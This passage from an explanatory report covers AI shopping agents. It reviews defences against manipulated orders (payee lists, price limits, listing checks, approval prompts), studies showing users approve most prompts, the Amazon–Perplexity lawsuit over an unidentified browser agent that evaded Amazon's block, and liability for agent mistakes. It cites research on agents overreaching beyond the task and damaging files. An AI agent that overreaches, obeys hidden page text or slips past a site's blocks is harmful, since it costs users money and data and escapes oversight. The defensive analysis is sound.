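Permissions and spending limits can block an attack without anyone recognising it. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's standard limits to the results of successful attacks. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a maximum amount stopped all 534 inflated prices. But the maximum stopped none of the 597 attempts to add an extra item, because they left the total unchanged.

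Another check compares every line of the order with the listing that the agent saw. In tests, it rejected altered orders without blocking any legitimate ones. However, it accepted all 68 orders that resulted from false claims, since each contained a real product at its displayed price.

For those orders, they proposed asking the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. This check flagged all 68 orders. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user had set no budget, but none of the eight with a budget. They play down a drawback of using budgets. If Ana allows up to $80, a seller could presumably steer her to a more expensive keyboard within that limit without triggering a question.

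### Do people read what they approve?

Many defences end by asking for the user's approval, but she may not look closely at the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study, included permission prompts for actions that went beyond the task. Participants who answered prompts as they came up approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3%. Writing rules in advance didn't help. In the first sample, the 16 people who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who only answered prompts.

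People also seem to become less attentive during a session. The software blog Hyrax, relaying a test by Anthropic, reports that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. Overall, they stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic used its results to justify making automatic approval the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

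Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A shopping prompt can have the same fault. "Buy the full-size keyboard for $78.50?" is accurate, but Ana can't tell from it that the agent rejected a cheaper keyboard because of a false claim. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

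Most of this evidence comes from programming, where an agent may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. A shopper who sees one screen before paying may read it more carefully. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people are attentive when decisions are few and important. The screen for approving the final order is therefore a good place to show the cheaper alternatives.

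### Undoing a mistake

If an attack gets past the other defences, the user needs a way to undo its effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts could show whether an action can be undone. A shop could also hold an agent's order for an hour before packing it, so that Ana can cancel without returning anything. This would suit purchases that can wait, such as a keyboard, but not a taxi ride.

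Reversal needs limits too. If the agent can cancel orders without asking, an injected instruction could make it cancel one the user wants. Some harm also can't be reversed. A shop can take back a keyboard and a bank can replace a card, but nobody can retrieve Ana's address once the agent has sent it to a stranger.

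## Who may keep an agent out, and who answers for what it does?

Shops in the United States may refuse to serve AI agents, but suing an agent's maker for hacking has been harder since August 2026. The change came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent called the Assistant.

### How the dispute began

Comet runs on the user's own computer. Suppose Ana opens Amazon in it and asks the Assistant for a keyboard:

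1. Her browser requests a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers choose the next step, such as a click on "Add to basket", and send it back.
4. The Assistant makes the click on her computer, and her browser passes it on to Amazon.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Marking the Assistant's requests in the User-Agent line would have let Amazon recognise and block them, but Perplexity declined to do so. PPC Land reports that Amazon alleges it blocked the Assistant in August 2025 and that Perplexity got around the block within 24 hours. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter on 31 October demanding that it stop, and sued on 4 November.

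Amazon argued that it was protecting its customers and had the right to set conditions. In its letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. The Assistant also didn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. In its lawsuit, Amazon likened Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025).

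Perplexity replied that users may choose their own tools. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Perplexity also said login details stay on the user's computer and accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements. Both companies had money at stake. Amazon sells advertising on the pages that an agent skips and is developing shopping agents of its own, while Perplexity's browser is less useful if large shops exclude it.

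The security risk was real, but it was mostly to users. Amazon's complaint cited press reports that attackers could hijack the Assistant to steal data. According to the law firm Bristows, the appeals court later called the cyber-risk argument "weak" because Amazon had offered little evidence of danger to itself.

Amazon's demand for openness was also bigger than it sounded, because if Perplexity had labelled the Assistant, Amazon could have shut it out the same day. Perplexity therefore had little reason to agree without a promise of access, which Amazon had little reason to give to an agent it couldn't recognise.

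On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that entered Facebook accounts with the users' permission and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. She found that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day (2026). But the appeals court suspended the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

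### Who "accessed" Amazon?

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, the federal law required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers, did so without authorisation or beyond what it was allowed, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damages. On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove the first of these requirements.

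The judges followed an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren*, in which "access" means entering a computer system or part of one. They found that Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's system directly, because only Ana's browser exchanges messages with Amazon. They also found that Perplexity hadn't entered by using the Assistant as its tool, because the user enters, with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions isn't enough to make Perplexity the one who enters. The Assistant itself couldn't break the law either, since the law covers people and companies and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person".

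The finding about direct contact is the firmest part of this reasoning. It is harder to say whose tool the Assistant is, because Ana chooses the goal while Perplexity's servers determine each click. The judges left open whether a maker with more control over its agent might count as entering, and how much control that would take.

They also had a reason to read the law narrowly. The same words define a crime, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking in, Ana might be guilty of helping it. Civil-liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading. The Californian law also covers causing someone else's access, which seems closer to what Perplexity's servers do, but the court held that the user was the relevant person under that law too.

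The decision is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They also left other legal claims open. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit can disagree. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

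### An agent on its maker's servers

Many agents run in a browser on their maker's servers, so they can work while the user's laptop is closed. With these agents, the maker's computer contacts the shop, and the court's firmest finding doesn't apply. National Law Review says this could change the result, as could a maker controlling the login details or an agent acting without a specific instruction. Wilson Sonsini advises makers to avoid direct connections between their systems and other companies' sites.

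An agent on its maker's servers is riskier for the maker than Comet, but the maker wouldn't necessarily lose, since Ana still chose the task. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case. A cable company stored customers' recordings of television programmes, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, Ana would be the one entering Amazon, even if her browser ran on a rented machine. The risk remains because *Cablevision* was about copyright and *Power Ventures* is still law in the Ninth Circuit.

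This distinction does little for security. With Comet, screenshots of Ana's account still go to Perplexity's servers. Two agents could buy the same keyboard for her and see the same private data, yet the law might treat only one agent's maker as having accessed the shop's site.

Amazon's remaining claims may test the August reasoning. On 21 September the company filed an amended complaint, and it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a federal judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly when people use those devices, the August reasoning won't protect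 Perplexity there.

### Terms, blocks and official entrances

McCarthy's article quotes a footnote in the August ruling that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind the people who accept them. The privacy association IAPP notes in an analysis that Amazon's rules on agents address its users, not third parties like Perplexity. Amazon could close Ana's account for using the Assistant, but few shops want to punish paying customers, and closing it wouldn't stop Perplexity from offering the Assistant to others.

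Perplexity's own staff may be an exception. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge thought a claim about the company's employees might be viable. An employee who tests Comet on Amazon is also a user and has presumably accepted the terms.

Amazon could also try claims that don't depend on the anti-hacking laws. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here the servers), interference with Amazon's contracts, and the copyright rule against getting around technical protections. An agent's maker faces more risk under the copyright rule if it works around a block than if it never met one.

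The August ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve every visitor. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Muse of browsing without identifying itself and of apparently storing login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

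Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits a company that lists other businesses in its own app better than it suits Ana, who uses her own Amazon account through a browser she chose. Her case is more like sending a friend to collect dinner. Amazon can still set rules for her agent, but it has to recognise the agent before it can apply them.

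To use an official interface, Perplexity would register with Amazon, accept terms in its own name and get a key. Amazon could decide which functions agents may call, how often and at what price, and could withdraw the key. Perplexity would have clear permission, which matters most for an agent that runs on its maker's servers. But it could no longer argue that only the user is accessing Amazon, and if it kept calling the interface after losing the key, Amazon would have a much stronger claim under anti-hacking law.

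The dispute would return if the interface offered less than the website, as Google's Gmail server does by letting only partners send mail. An agent's maker would then be tempted to use the browser for whatever the interface left out. Amazon could argue that it already offers agents a way in, and Perplexity could argue that Ana's choice of tool means little if Amazon decides what the tool can do.

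### The wrong ticket

Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy the cheapest flight to San José on 12 March, spending up to $400. She means the capital of Costa Rica, where her sister lives. The agent buys a $310 non-refundable ticket to San Jose, California. The airline described the flight correctly and is ready to fly her there.

Ana probably has a contract with the airline. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract just because an "electronic agent" took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, allows two electronic agents to make a contract even if nobody reviews what they do. It defines an electronic agent as an automated means of acting without a person's review, which easily covers an AI agent. Ana used the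 agent for this sort of purchase, so a court would probably treat the order as hers.

The state act lets a person undo some mistakes made when dealing with a seller's program, if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct them and she reports them promptly. However, it covers errors made "by the individual", and Ana's agent made this one. Even if a court overlooked that, an airline that shows the full itinerary before payment has given the agent a chance to catch the mistake.

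The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. One provision would prevent the airline from relying on an order that Ana had no reason to expect, if the airline knew this or should have known. That might help her if the agent bought 400 seats, but not if it bought one ordinary ticket to the wrong city. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

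The payment was probably authorised too. Under US rules, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but a charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Ana gave the agent her card and a limit of $400. With a debit card, a payment by someone she gave the card to generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank that person may no longer use it. These rules are about people, and a court might instead treat the agent's charge as Ana's own, with the same result. An AP2 mandate or a payment token would show that $310 was within her limit, which would help the bank's case more than Ana's.

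Ana therefore bears the loss by default. But when someone books directly with an airline at least a week before the flight, US rules require the airline either to allow free cancellation for 24 hours or to hold the fare free of charge. If the agent sends Ana the booking promptly and she reads it, she may lose nothing.

Different facts would change the outcome. These are inferences from rules written for people and simpler programs, and courts have had little occasion to apply them to AI agents:

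| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wrote only "San José" | Ana | The agent had authority, and the airline did nothing wrong |
| She wrote "Costa Rica" and the agent missed it | Ana towards the airline, with a possible claim against the agent's maker | The airline received a normal order; the rest depends on the maker's terms and on consumer law |
| The airline's interface gave the wrong city | Airline | It misdescribed what it sold |
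| The agent paid $520 despite the $400 limit | Unclear | The limit may have bound the agent's maker, the payment company or neither |
| A thief used the agent's stolen key | Mostly the bank or merchant | Ana didn't authorise the thief |
| Hidden text on a page misled the agent | Unclear | Ana authorised the agent, but an attacker chose the purchase |

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The case is close to the one in the third row. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Small-claims decisions like this don't bind other courts, but it is an ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers.

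Ana's claim against the agent's maker is the hardest to predict. Makers usually limit their liability in their terms, and suing over $310 is rarely worth the effort. Yet the maker can do the most to prevent the mistake, for example by having the agent ask which San José she means. It could also insure her cheaply. If one booking in 1,000 is wrong and each mistake costs $310, a full guarantee costs 31 cents per booking. The maker would then save money by making its agent more careful. But users with a guarantee may be careless about what they ask for, and the confusion over "San José" is partly Ana's mistake.

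### What public bodies have said

Few of the official statements are binding, and most of the binding rules are older than AI agents:

| Body | Position | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | A business answers for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent | Guidance, but on consumer law that the CMA can enforce with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
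| US standards agency NIST | Working on standards for agents, including their identity and permissions | Voluntary, unless a contract or another agency requires them |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Organisations should limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and inform its users | Voluntary framework; ordinary laws still apply |
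| European Union | General consumer and payment rules | Binding, mostly through national laws |

The CMA's guidance mainly concerns agents that a business uses to deal with its customers, such as an airline's chatbot. But the maker of Ana's agent is also a business, and Ana is its customer, so by the same reasoning it would answer for an agent that misled her about which results were sponsored. It wouldn't necessarily have to refund her for every honest mistake. If she pays for the agent and UK law applies, she may also be able to argue that the maker failed to provide its service with reasonable care and skill.

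EU law wouldn't do much for her either. People who buy online usually have 14 days to change their minds, but this right doesn't cover passenger transport. A bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and a record that her card was used doesn't by itself prove that she authorised the payment. But Ana did authorise the agent. The EU's new product liability rules cover software but not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't cover a wasted ticket.

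Two EU rules are hard to apply to agents. The first requires a seller to make sure that a consumer explicitly acknowledges her obligation to pay when she places an order, or the order doesn't bind her. It isn't clear whether an agent's click is enough. The second requires banks to check the customer's identity with two independent factors for most online payments, and to link her approval to the amount and the payee. Ana can't give that approval if she is asleep when the agent finds a flight, but the merchant can collect the payment under a permission she approved earlier. She can then ask for a refund if the permission didn't give an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. A $310 charge under a $400 limit probably wouldn't meet the second condition.

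### Four proposals

One proposal is to require agents to identify themselves, as Amazon asked Perplexity to do, so that shops can single out the badly behaved ones. The strongest objection is that a shop can use this identification to shut out competitors, a realistic worry given Amazon's treatment of Muse. A narrower rule could require identification only when an agent logs in or buys something.

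Another option is to require the makers of agents to keep records of what the user asked, what the agent saw and what it did. In the San José case, such a record would show whether Ana wrote "Costa Rica". But a complete record would compromise her privacy, because it would also contain any mail from her sister or her doctor that the agent read before booking. The maker would also be keeping the main evidence against itself. The maker could store less, for a shorter time, and give Ana her own copy, though a less complete record would settle fewer disputes.

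A duty of loyalty would require the maker to put the user's interests before its own, as the law already requires of trustees. The maker then couldn't accept money from an airline to steer Ana towards its flights. However, a court would find it hard to tell a disloyal choice from a poor one, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced the choice. A ban on undisclosed payments would be easier to enforce, since payments leave records. The ban wouldn't stop a maker from favouring its own shop or payment service unless it covered those too.

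The fourth proposal is a right of access for users' agents. In a commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal, the lawyer Zefang (Jeff) Wu argues for a presumption that an agent acting for a user is authorised. This would protect people's choice of tools from companies that want to keep shoppers looking at advertisements. The strongest objection is that a shop would have to bear the traffic and security risks of agents it didn't choose, and might lose advertising revenue that helps pay for its service. A large shop could probably cope better than a small one.

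EU banking law offers a precedent by making banks give other payment companies access to a customer's account when she agrees. Those companies must have a licence or registration and identify themselves to the bank, and the bank can refuse access if it has evidence of fraud. Under a similar rule for shops, Amazon would learn which agent was calling but couldn't turn it away merely for competing with Amazon's own agent. Regulators would still have to decide who grants the licences, and whether a person who writes an agent for herself needs one.
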